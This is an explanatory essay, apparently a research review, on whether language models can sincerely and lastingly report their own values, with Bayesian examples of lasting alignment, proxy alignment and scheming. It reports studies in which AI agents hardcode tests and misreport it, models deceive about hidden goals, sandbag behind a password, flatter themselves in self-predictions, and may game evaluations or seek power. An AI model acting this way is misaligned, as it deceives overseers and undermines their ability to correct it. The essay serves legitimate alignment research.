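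A model with strange motives could therefore report that it would refuse to seize power, and that report could remain true, even if the model couldn't truthfully say that it shared all our values. Carlsmith still sees ways this could go wrong, such as a model with its own long-term aims looking for a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that such refusals would hold, but thinks depending on them in an AI smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

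## What do experiments show about language models' reports on their own values?

Researchers can give a language model a known habit or aim and ask the model about it, as Li and colleagues did. They can then train the model further and ask again. This line of work began in 2024, when Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to predict properties of their own answers.

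Most of the experiments test whether a model's report is sincere or accurate. Very few test whether it stays true over time, although the forager's report misled the questioner because it didn't.

### Can researchers get models to stop lying?

Wang and colleagues raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%, averaged over five quite different situations. These figures don't measure how often Claude lies in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose situations in which it lies.

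Two of the five situations use an ordinary Claude model. In one, a user asks a multiple-choice question and mentions wanting the answer for something harmful, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. The model answers wrongly, although it gets the same question right when the user has no harmful purpose. In the other, the model plays a role, such as a campaign worker talking to a voter, that puts it under pressure to deny a fact. The other three situations use Claude models with special training. One does badly at maths unless the prompt contains a password, one follows coded instructions and denies knowing about them, and one pursues a hidden goal.

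Wang and colleagues trained the models on other conversations, in which an AI with harmful instructions (to play down dangerous car faults, for example) admits to them when asked. They left out examples from the situations being tested because developers can't look up the right answer about a model's private plans, so a useful method has to work without it. The training raised the honesty rate to 52%, and a prompt stating that the output would be completely honest accounted for the rest of the rise. More elaborate methods, such as adding random noise to a model's internal activity, generally did worse.

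Honest answers were hardest to get from the model with the hidden goal, the case most like asking a model about its values. This model began as Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training described 52 invented flaws in the scoring systems that companies use to train AI, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It learned to exploit 47 of these flaws and to give innocent explanations when asked why. Prompting alone got honest answers from it 10% of the time, and honesty training got them 36% of the time.

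Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well this model knows its own goal, so they can't say what the highest possible score would be. Some of its denials may be mistakes, which making the model more honest wouldn't correct. Li and colleagues got nearly complete confessions from GPT-4.1, but the hidden objective was written in that model's prompt.

Another approach, which OpenAI has explored, is to train a model to give a separate "confession" about its own misbehaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) mentions it alongside the work of Li and colleagues as a way to get honest self-reports.

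Models' reasoning suggests that they often know about misconduct they could confess. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. Two judges compared each agent's reasoning with its report to the user. The reasoning showed that the agent recognized the contradiction in 97% of the episodes. In 34%, the agent described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. In at least a fifth of the episodes, the agent recognized the contradiction but either left it out of its report or implied that the code was sound.

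At least one of these agents had an innocent reason. It edited a test that wrongly expected "hello world" to contain three words, and reasoned that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary". But the agents that kept quiet knew the relevant facts, so a method for making models sincere could have worked on them.

### What can a model notice about itself?

A model's sincere report of its values is only useful if the model can detect what those values are. Conversation alone can't show whether it can, since the model may just be imitating how people describe their thoughts.

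Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting the "thoughts" into the model himself. To get a pattern that represented dust, for example, he recorded Claude's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it said it noticed something before it mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

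Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength and the best part of the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to notice one. The injections didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to begin its answer with an out-of-place word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident, but when he had injected the pattern for bread beforehand, it accepted the word as its own. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state. Participants in the choice blindness experiments usually failed to make a similar check when the experimenter handed them the wrong photograph.

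Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail, and add details about their supposed experiences that nobody can verify. Noticing an injected word is also very different from knowing what one would do with power. But the two most capable models he tested did best, so this ability may improve.

Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran similar injections on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, although its internal activity showed clear signs of detection, which faded in the last stages before it answered. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the rate at which it reported injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial that it notices anything unusual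 may therefore give developers little evidence about what it has detected.

Habits are closer to values than single words are. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes the best-known work on models' reports of their habits, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code or making high-risk decisions. The examples never described the behaviour in words, but the models could later describe it without being shown any examples at that point. Similarly, a forager can know that she would share food with her sister without anyone having told her so.

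### Do models know how they will behave?

In Betley's experiments, the researchers trained a model to have one strong habit and then asked the model about it. Developers usually want to know about behavior across many situations that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether 12 models could predict their own behaviour. They used nine sets of tests covering bias, flattery, cheating, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They measured how often each model behaved in a given way in various situations and asked it to predict those rates. One test covers a range of academic subjects and measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when a user pushes back. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject.

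A model could predict its own behaviour well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. To control for this, Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model about "capable AI agents in general", and checked whether other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour just as well. They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
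|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

So the models' answers about themselves contained almost nothing specific to them. Similarly, the students Nisbett and Wilson tested gave explanations of their own judgements that matched strangers' guesses. Blandfort and Pawar also gave models records of their own past behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, used the same records to make better predictions about the models than they made about themselves.

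The one reliable effect of asking about the model itself was more flattering answers. When the behaviour was harmful and the models had only a description of the situation, their estimates of how often they would engage in it were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. On a test of misuse, they understated their own rates by an average of 42 points. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't take a statement like "I would not" as reassurance.

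The models predicted their own behavior poorly even though it had distinct patterns to predict. On the tests of following company policy, models differed greatly in which situations led them to break the policy, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Self-reports from the three most advanced models they tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as accurate as those from smaller models, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

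These tests are harder than the questions the forager faced. A person may be right that she values honesty and still not know whether she gives in more easily in arguments about law or about biology. The results are strong evidence against using a model's predictions to find the particular situations in which it will misbehave, but weaker evidence against a broad statement about what it cares about, as long as that statement has some connection to how it behaves.

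### Do stated values guide what models do?

When researchers ask a model to choose one outcome from each of many pairs, its choices usually fit a consistent ranking. Some of these rankings are worrying because they place the lives of people from some countries above the lives of people from others.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings predict what motivates a model. They worked out how seven models rank religions, animals, countries and policies, and these rankings predicted 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving the lives of people of some nationality. Each pair of prompts used one outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one from the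 bottom third. AI judges picked the better piece of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for.

The models wrote no better for the outcomes they preferred. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, close to the 50% expected by chance. The models could have written better, because entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort to the prompt.

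The rankings may only reflect a habit of answering such questions. Or they may reflect real preferences, but the models do their best whoever benefits, like a translator who takes the same care over a speech she disagrees with. We might expect this because companies train models to be helpful to everyone. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations, but either way, a developer couldn't have used the rankings to predict the quality of the work.

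Values do affect models' work in some cases. In the same experiment, models wrote worse when a win would fund something plainly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persist in a task that leads to a donation depends on the recipient. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Broad objections to causing harm seem to affect models' behavior more reliably than finer preferences between outcomes.

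The measured gap between stated values and choices also depends on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed with their choices in particular cases. When the researchers let models say they were neutral about a value and counted only the values they endorsed, the match with forced choices improved substantially. When models could also decline to choose, the match fell to about zero or below because so many declined. Surveys of family size have a similar problem with women who answer "up to God".

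A model's answers can also be a better guide to some of its values than to others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to questions to predict how they will play games involving money. The analysis covers only the last round, when players have no reason to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with. Errors about the other player's money and the environment varied from game to game.

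### What happens to a report when training changes the model?

Researchers can easily produce some changes in a model's values. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, may lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same questions before and after its character changes.

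Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers to 320 provocative questions were, counting the worst of ten answers to each. They also asked the models to describe themselves, for instance by choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or by giving themselves a score.

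The models' self-descriptions followed the change, so a company that had accidentally damaged a model in this way could have found out by asking it. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness averaged 0.07 at the start and 0.71 after the trivia training. The models first rated themselves close to zero for misalignment, but after the training they rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

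The models were worse at reporting how far they had recovered. After the corrective training, the trivia models' self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, close to where they began, but their harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, since the full-sized GPT-4.1 recovered almost completely. The two scales measure different things, so the exact numbers are not closely comparable. Still, a company that relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have thought the corrective training had worked much better than it did.

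Weckauff and colleagues found a more serious failure. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad material, then showed it descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled. Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice or bad medical advice were harmful, and they picked the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned system every time, even though they gave harmful answers to between 65% and 97% of the test questions, again counting the worst of ten attempts.

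Weckauff and colleagues also showed the models pairs of answers, one of them their own, and asked which they were more likely to have written. The model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful.

The form of the question seems to matter here. When these three models rated themselves on several scales, their misalignment scores rose from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41, so their self-image had partly shifted. Someone who saw only the models' choices between two descriptions would have missed this warning. Vaugrante and colleagues got an average score of 0.36 from their own insecure-code models.

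Weckauff and colleagues suggest that even the correct self-reports may not come from introspection. A model that has learned to give terrible medical advice may have learned to play a malicious character, which would say it was malicious. On this account, self-description and conduct usually change together because both belong to the same role, but training can also change one without the other. The researchers' preliminary look inside the models fits this, since the patterns for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly independent.

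Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training rewards what works, can also change a model's honesty without anyone intending it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes experiments on two models that had already been trained in good character, one on rules that its trainers simply assigned and the other on rules grounded in values. After being rewarded for cheating on programming tasks, the first model cheated on new ones in 52% of cases and the second in 13%. Ordinary training on programming tasks, with no deliberate opportunities to cheat, also made both models more likely to lie under pressure. The rate rose from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. The tests measured only what the models did, so they don't show whether the models would have reported the change. But if either model had accurately described how often it lied before this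 training, the description would have been out of date afterward.

Starting with good values did little to protect models from emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models trained on different mixtures of text about AI, some of which produced much better behavior than others. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became misaligned and gave about equally extreme answers. Before the fine-tuning, an accurate report from the best-behaved model would have been more reassuring than reports from the others, but it would not have helped anyone predict the misalignment.

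### Could a model predict the change beforehand?

The models Vaugrante and colleagues tested reported a change after it had happened, which is like interviewing the forager's descendants about their small families. A direct test of the thought experiment would ask a model what it will become before it changes.

At least some of the changes caused by fine-tuning are predictable in principle. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that after harmful fine-tuning, a model's answer to a question tends to be more malicious the closer the question is to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. The rank correlation between distance from the training examples and maliciousness averaged -0.73 over 12 combinations of models and data. Before fine-tuning begins, researchers who have the training data can therefore find information in the model about which questions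 it is likely to answer maliciously, but the model may not be able to report that information when asked.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found another early warning inside a model, a feature associated with a toxic character. This feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. Unlike the measure of distance, it works only once training has begun.

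Language models can also forecast the behavior of other models. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model reads a description of some training data and estimates the probability that fine-tuning on it will make a particular model choose misaligned answers more often. The researchers then fine-tune that model and ask the new version 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each. They count a change only if it is larger than the drift that harmless training causes in the same model. The forecaster judges what the data will do, so it is more like a demographer studying the forager's people than like the forager.

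Knowing more about the training doesn't always improve such forecasts. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict how far a model's loss will fall by the end of a training run. On one group of 47 runs, Claude Opus 5 did fairly well when given only the loss so far, with a skill score of 0.565. When it was also told how many times the training would repeat the same data, its score fell to 0.007. It expected the model to memorize the data and typically predicted a fall in loss 2.7 times as large as the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better with the extra information across the whole set of fine-tuning runs. A plausible theory of training misled a very capable model even about loss, which is much simpler to predict than values.

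Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved. Suppose a model gives in to pressure 20% of the time, and learning to report this makes it more careful, so the rate drops to 14%. Its report of 20% is now out of date. The report would still be accurate only if the model's rate after training matched the rate it had learned to report. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem.

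Some researchers have begun training models to predict how fine-tuning would change their own answers, but they haven't yet tested this on cases where the effects are hard to foresee. No study seems to have asked a model to predict its own values, or its successor's, after a large gain in capability and then checked the prediction. The central claim of the thought experiment therefore remains largely untested in AI.

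### A test across model generations

AI companies are in a good position to run this test, because they regularly replace their models with more capable ones. It would have four steps:

1. Before training the new model, choose a few hundred situations that test honesty, obedience to limits, and willingness to take power or money. Include some that the current model isn't capable enough to handle.
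2. Ask the current model how often it would act badly in each situation, how often it would do so with better tools and more time, and how often its successor will. Measure its actual conduct wherever possible.
3. Lock the predictions away.
4. Put the successor in the same situations and compare its conduct with the predictions.

The predictions need a simple rival, since many things will stay the same from one model to the next. The obvious one is the assumption that nothing will change. If the current model misleads users in 4% of cases, this forecast says that its successor will too. The model's skill as a forecaster is then

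skill = 1 − (average error of its predictions ÷ average error of the no-change forecast)

A skill score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than assuming no change, and a negative score means they were worse. Suppose the model predicts that its successor will mislead users in 10% of cases, and the true figure is 20%. Its prediction is off by 10 percentage points and the no-change forecast is off by 16, so its skill score in this situation is 1 − 10/16, or about 0.38.

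That apparent foresight might not come from self-knowledge. To check, the company should give the same information to a different model and ask it for a forecast, as Blandfort and Pawar do. If that model forecasts 12%, it is off by only 8 points and its skill is 0.5, so the company would have learned more from it than from the first model's forecast about itself. The company should also check how much models change after routine retraining that adds no new abilities, as *Alignment Forecasting* does with harmless data, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the capability gain.

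The questions about better tools should be scored separately from the questions about a successor. If Pope is right about how much differences in training matter, models should be much better at predicting what they would do with new tools than at predicting what their successors would do.

Keeping the predictions secret matters because a successor may learn from anything the company publishes. *Alignment Pretraining* claims in its full title that "AI discourse causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". If the new model's training text included a thousand predictions that it would be honest, they might make it more honest, and the old model would appear to have foreseen a change that its predictions helped cause.

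The successor may also recognize that it is in a test. Several of the advanced models that Blandfort and Pawar studied behaved almost identically in all the multi-step tasks, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had noticed the testing. If the successor behaved well because it noticed the test, a reassuring prediction would look correct. Comparing the predictions with records of its behavior in real use would help, though those records would seldom include rare and dangerous opportunities.

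One new model provides only one capability gain, however many situations the company tests, so it would take several generations of models from several companies to show a pattern. But a company could get the first results now by asking a model it has kept from a few generations ago about successors that already exist. The old model's training text ends before anyone had written about those successors, so it would have to answer as the forager would, without having seen how things turned out.

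## How much should a sincere report count, and would better questions reveal more?

Until a company has tested its models' predictions across several generations, its staff must decide how far to trust a model's answer without knowing how often such answers prove accurate. They can still work out how much the answer should change their minds by comparing how likely a safe model and each kind of unsafe model would be to give it.

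### A worked example

Suppose a model is lastingly aligned, proxy-aligned or scheming. A lastingly aligned model shares its developers' aims and will still share them after a capability gain. A proxy-aligned model has goals that fit those aims only for now. Before asking the model anything, the developers put the chances at 40%, 40% and 20%. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented for illustration.

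The developers have trained the model to be honest, and they ask whether it is aligned. A lastingly aligned model says yes 95% of the time, since even a good model may express doubts. A proxy-aligned model says yes 90% of the time, because it believes it is aligned. A scheming model says yes only 2% of the time, when the honesty training fails.

The model says yes. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, tells the developers to multiply the chance of each condition by the chance that a model in that condition would have said yes:

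- Lastingly aligned: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.380
- Proxy-aligned: 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.360
- Scheming: 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004

These add up to 0.744. Dividing each by that total gives about 51% for lasting alignment, 48% for proxy alignment and 0.5% for scheming.

The developers have almost ruled out scheming with one question, but they have learned almost nothing about whether the model's alignment will last. A lastingly aligned model was only 1.06 times as likely to say yes as a proxy-aligned one (0.95 ÷ 0.90), so the odds between the two have hardly changed.

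Now suppose they find a follow-up question that a lastingly aligned model would answer reassuringly 90% of the time, a proxy-aligned model 50% of the time and a scheming model 2% of the time. A reassuring answer raises the probability of lasting alignment from 51% to 66% and lowers that of proxy alignment to 34%, with scheming close to zero. A worrying answer changes the probabilities more, cutting lasting alignment to 17% and raising proxy alignment to 81%, so the question is worth asking mainly because the model might fail it.

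Five different follow-up questions of this quality, all answered reassuringly, would raise the probability of lasting alignment to about 95%. But that figure holds only if passing one question makes a proxy-aligned model no more likely to pass the next. If the model answers all five from the same mistaken belief about itself, it will pass them all, and the developers will have learned no more than they would from one. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave consistent predictions about themselves when asked the same questions again, even though those predictions had almost no connection with what the models did.

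### How much depends on the assumptions?

The table shows the probabilities after the first yes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Lastingly aligned | Proxy-aligned | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 51% | 48% | 0.5% |
| A scheming model says yes 64% of the time | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| The starting chances are 10%, 70% and 20% | 13% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Nearly all misaligned models know they are misaligned | 91% | 6% | 3% |

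The 64% comes from Wang and colleagues' study of a model with a hidden goal, which gave honest answers only 36% of the time after honesty training. If schemers lied that often, a yes would reduce the chance of scheming only from 20% to 15%. Developers who are already pessimistic about lasting alignment, as Soares is, will justifiably stay pessimistic after a yes.

The last row gives the best case for simply asking. Its estimate comes from *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?*, an exploratory essay about "unknowingly misaligned" models, whose human overseers can predict their future bad behaviour better than the models themselves can. Three things would all have to be true of such a model. It can't discover its values by introspection (25% likely), it can't work them out by thinking about its past conduct or imagining future situations (30%), and it can't find them by running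 experiments on itself, although humans can by experimenting on it (60%). Multiplying these gives a 4.5% chance that all three are true.

In the example, models that aren't lastingly aligned start with 60% of the probability. If only 4.5% of those are unaware of it, and we count all the rest as schemers, then an honest yes raises the probability of lasting alignment from 40% to 91%, because a schemer answering honestly would have said no.

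The essay's writer calls these very quick guesses, and 4.5% is probably too low for this purpose. Multiplying the three figures treats them as independent, but a model that is bad at introspection is probably bad at reflection too. The condition that humans can find the model's values also matters less here, because an honest but mistaken yes misleads developers whether or not they could have found the truth another way. If we drop that condition and assume every model that fails at introspection also fails at reflection, the figure rises to 25%. An honest yes would then raise the probability of lasting alignment to about 73%, which is still a large improvement.

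But the forager failed at foresight rather than introspection. The essay describes a similar route to misalignment, in which a model behaves well until it sees an obvious chance to take over, thinks about it, and decides to try. Better introspection beforehand might have found nothing. If most misalignment arises this way, the proxy-aligned share could be much larger than 25%, and the original example would be closer to the truth.

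### Offers that separate fitness from its proxies

A useful follow-up question describes a situation in which the proxy and the training objective favor different choices. Soares asks such questions about humans and fitness. In one, a stranger offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that provides the same fitness benefits, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but through calculation and with more foresight. If you worry that potential partners would find you dull, the stranger will make you more attractive by exactly enough to compensate. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers to refuse too.

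Shoshannah Tekofsky objected to this test in an essay now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. She thought people would refuse because the offer sounds like brain surgery by someone they have no reason to trust. She proposed gentler versions. In one, a pill makes you crave exactly the foods your body needs and makes unhealthy food taste horrible. In another, a genie has found you the perfect partner, who will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. Tekofsky expected most single people to agree to meet this partner, and most people to want at least one of the pills she described.

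She was probably right about that, but her versions are worse tests. One reader said he would take the food pill because he was trying to lose weight and wanted a longer, more pleasant life, and that having more children hadn't crossed his mind. Good health helps with almost any goal, so wanting the pill reveals very little about someone's goals. The genie's offer has the same defect, since people want a perfect partner for many reasons besides children. Asking an AI model whether it would like to be better at its job would reveal very little about its goals for the same reason.

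Tekofsky also argued that some people do maximize fitness. She said they choose partners for their health and parenting and give up careers that don't suit family life, and that they will become the majority within a few generations because they have the most children. She said a change during her first pregnancy left her feeling like part of an organism stretching across generations, whose needs came before her own.

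One reply to this was that someone maximizing fitness would already have cared about her cousins in the same way before the pregnancy, only less, because relatedness is 1/8 for a cousin and 1/2 for a child. Pregnancy would have changed whom she could help, but it wouldn't have given her a new kind of concern. Tekofsky's description sounds more like a mother's love for her child, which selection produced but which doesn't involve calculating fitness. Her experience also shows that an honest report may not last, since a year earlier she could have described her deepest motives honestly and left this one out.

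Tekofsky then mentioned fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to father their patients' children. Another reader replied that even these men had far fewer children than they could have. None seems to have bribed other doctors to use him as a donor or spent his savings on surrogate mothers, though doctors can usually afford several. Tekofsky accepted the criticism and marked the essay as deprecated. She explained that she had used "optimizer" in the everyday sense of someone who leans strongly towards a goal, while her critics meant someone who keeps searching for new ways to achieve it and gives up everything else for it. Her narrower complaint about wording is still reasonable, because people may turn down a frightening offer only out of fear.

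The DNA-replacement treatment that Yudkowsky and Soares describe avoids most of this problem, because a parent has few reasons to refuse it apart from caring about DNA. A parent who accepts gives up what selection rewarded and keeps what they love. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a handful of people may really care about spreading their genes. They suspect that others mainly want to beat the competition, and would compete to have the most DNA-free children if those became normal. They also note that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who wanted to maximize their fitness would pay the banks.

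A similar question could offer an AI model a substitute for the people it says it wants to help. For example, would creating a billion simulated users who are easy to please and always satisfied be as good as helping real people with their problems? A model that wanted satisfied users might sincerely say yes, and its developers would learn something they could not have learned by asking "Are you aligned?"

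### Which of these could an early human have answered?

A question about genomes would have meant nothing to the forager, but the questioner could try to translate the DNA offer. He might say that a healer can protect her child from all illness and leave the child unchanged, except that it will no longer be of her blood. She might refuse, because "blood" suggests belonging to her family. If he left out the part about blood, she would accept at once without knowing what she was giving up. Her answer would depend more on the translation than on what she valued.

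The forager could have understood the offer about beauty, because she knew what it was like to enjoy a song or a view and could imagine trading that pleasure for an unfailing sense of where to find food. But Tekofsky's complaint applies even more strongly here. A stranger who offered to take away her joy would probably sound like a sorcerer, so she would have good reason to refuse, no matter what she wanted from life.

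A much better question for her is whether she would choose one more child of her own or three more for her sister. She has fed her sister's children and has some idea what each extra child costs, so she could answer partly from experience. If she chose her own child, the questioner would learn that she wasn't maximizing fitness, but he still wouldn't know how, or how far, her descendants would depart from it.

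The best question for that would be about contraception itself. The questioner could describe a root that stops babies from coming for as long as a woman eats it, and ask a forager when she would eat it. Women in Matlab mostly used contraceptives to delay the next child and went on to have about five, so an honest forager might have predicted longer gaps between births and a somewhat smaller family. She could not have predicted a family of two, because she knew nothing of school fees, salaries or cities. The questioner could describe those too, but she would then be guessing how she would feel about a life she could barely picture.

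He also has an advantage over AI developers, because he comes from the future and knows to ask about contraception. Someone from her own time would have had no reason to invent the root, and might have asked about drought or war instead. Developers can ask a model about the abilities they expect it to gain, but the option that would let it satisfy its proxies without serving their aims may be one nobody has thought of.

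### Which questions would tell developers the most?

Questions about trade-offs or comparisons seem to reveal more than direct questions. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly for a rate, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.09 when the question presented the choice as a conflict between the model's own values, and to 0.22 when it asked which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour. Comparisons probably work better because a model can rank two situations without disclosing how often it misbehaves in either. On a test of misuse, comparisons still revealed something even though the models denied everything when asked directly.

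But asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave produced a correlation of 0.16, so comparisons may partly recover knowledge about AI assistants as a group. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question when developers can't measure behaviour directly, because it draws less flattering answers. It is a sensible way to find situations that are risky for most models, but it can't show whether this particular model is lastingly aligned or proxy-aligned. If a model gives the answer that any assistant would give, that answer is equally likely in either case, so by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change the odds.

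Questions about new powers come closer to what developers need to know. For example, developers could ask a model what it would do if nobody could switch it off, or if it could run a million copies of itself. Millidge argues that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it, which gives some reason to expect a sensible answer even from a model that lacks these powers.

Asking the question risks changing the model. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* considers a model whose developers removed stories about AI takeovers from its training text, so it hardly ever thinks of taking over. A detailed question about unlimited power would introduce the idea. The essay also raises the concern that a model convinced it has a misaligned goal might pursue that goal more consistently. But if the model and its developers both know that their goals conflict, they might be able to strike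 a deal. Developers could reduce the danger by questioning isolated copies first and keeping those conversations from other copies.

The essay also shows why "I'm not sure what I'll want" can be a worrying answer. Someone who thinks she may want children one day might freeze her eggs now to keep the option open. Similarly, a model that suspects it may turn out to have ambitious goals has a reason to gain influence early, whatever they are. So developers should ask an uncertain model what it is doing about its uncertainty, since an honest model could tell them.

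Questions of this kind would miss some changes. If someone has secretly trained a model to serve them whenever it sees a password, the model may have no information about this until the password appears. One reader of the essay made the more general point that a model may describe its present character well but have little information about the many other characters it could slip into during a long task.

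When developers ask a model about its successor, they are asking about a system it has never encountered. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which ran 54 trials with six models that could write instructions for later versions of themselves. Each model's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behavior in every conversation, began blank. The model could draft new instructions, test them in conversations, and adopt them with a message to the next version, or it could stop. Some trials set no goal, and others asked the model to make itself happier or better.

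Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared among the stated values of all six models and persisted as the instructions changed. In one trial GPT-4o rewrote its instructions about a hundred times. This persistence doesn't establish that a model can hand its values on. Stroganov points out that the study measures what the instructions say, not what the models do. The underlying model also stayed the same throughout each trial, whereas a real successor would be more capable than the model before it.

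Repeated questioning looks like the most promising approach, because each answer only has to be accurate when the model gives it, and the model doesn't have to predict anything. The models that Vaugrante and colleagues damaged could often report the damage. Developers should ask about the same trade-offs each time, so that they can notice a shift even if each answer sounds acceptable by itself. If a model once said it would stop work rather than take a 1% risk of harming a user, and now says it would accept a 5% risk, developers should find out why before giving it more freedom.

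Interviews have to be frequent enough to catch changes in a model's aims. If those aims can change during a week-long task, a monthly interview may come too late. The model also has to stay honest between interviews. If the change in its aims also gives it a reason to lie, its answers in the next interview will sound as reassuring as before.

### What can honesty convey?

A perfectly honest model can report only what it believes, and it may have no settled belief about its future values. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, which helps explain why the forager's honesty wasn't enough.

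They represent the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. In one of their examples, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. No instrument recorded sunshine, so the AI has to infer the answer using its own picture of how weather works, which may be wrong. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful when Y really does equal y. The answer is honest when, for every other possible value z,

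P(Y = y | what the AI has observed) ≥ P(Y = z | what the AI has observed)

where P is the AI's own probability. In other words, an honest answer is the AI's best guess.

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how an honest answer can be false. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, so he occasionally makes a wrong call that nobody with his information could have avoided. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he ignores them and makes a bad call. Greater ability would help the second referee but not the first.

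They prove that, under some technical assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI's honest answers will also be true if it is "in a position to correctly guess". This condition is stricter than it sounds, because the AI's observations must leave no real doubt about the answer. Whether a model will still accept being switched off after two more capability gains depends on training the company hasn't planned and on discoveries nobody has made. The model's observations leave plenty of doubt about this, so the proof doesn't show that its answer would be true, however capable and honest it is. It could do everything right and still be wrong, as could the first referee and the forager speaking for her descendants.

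The definition also shows why developers should ask for a probability when they question a model about its future values. If a model thinks there is a 55% chance that it will still accept being switched off, its honest best guess is yes, and a model that is 99% sure would give the same answer. Friedl and colleagues chose to study best guesses because language models usually make plain statements, but they note that a question can also ask for a probability.

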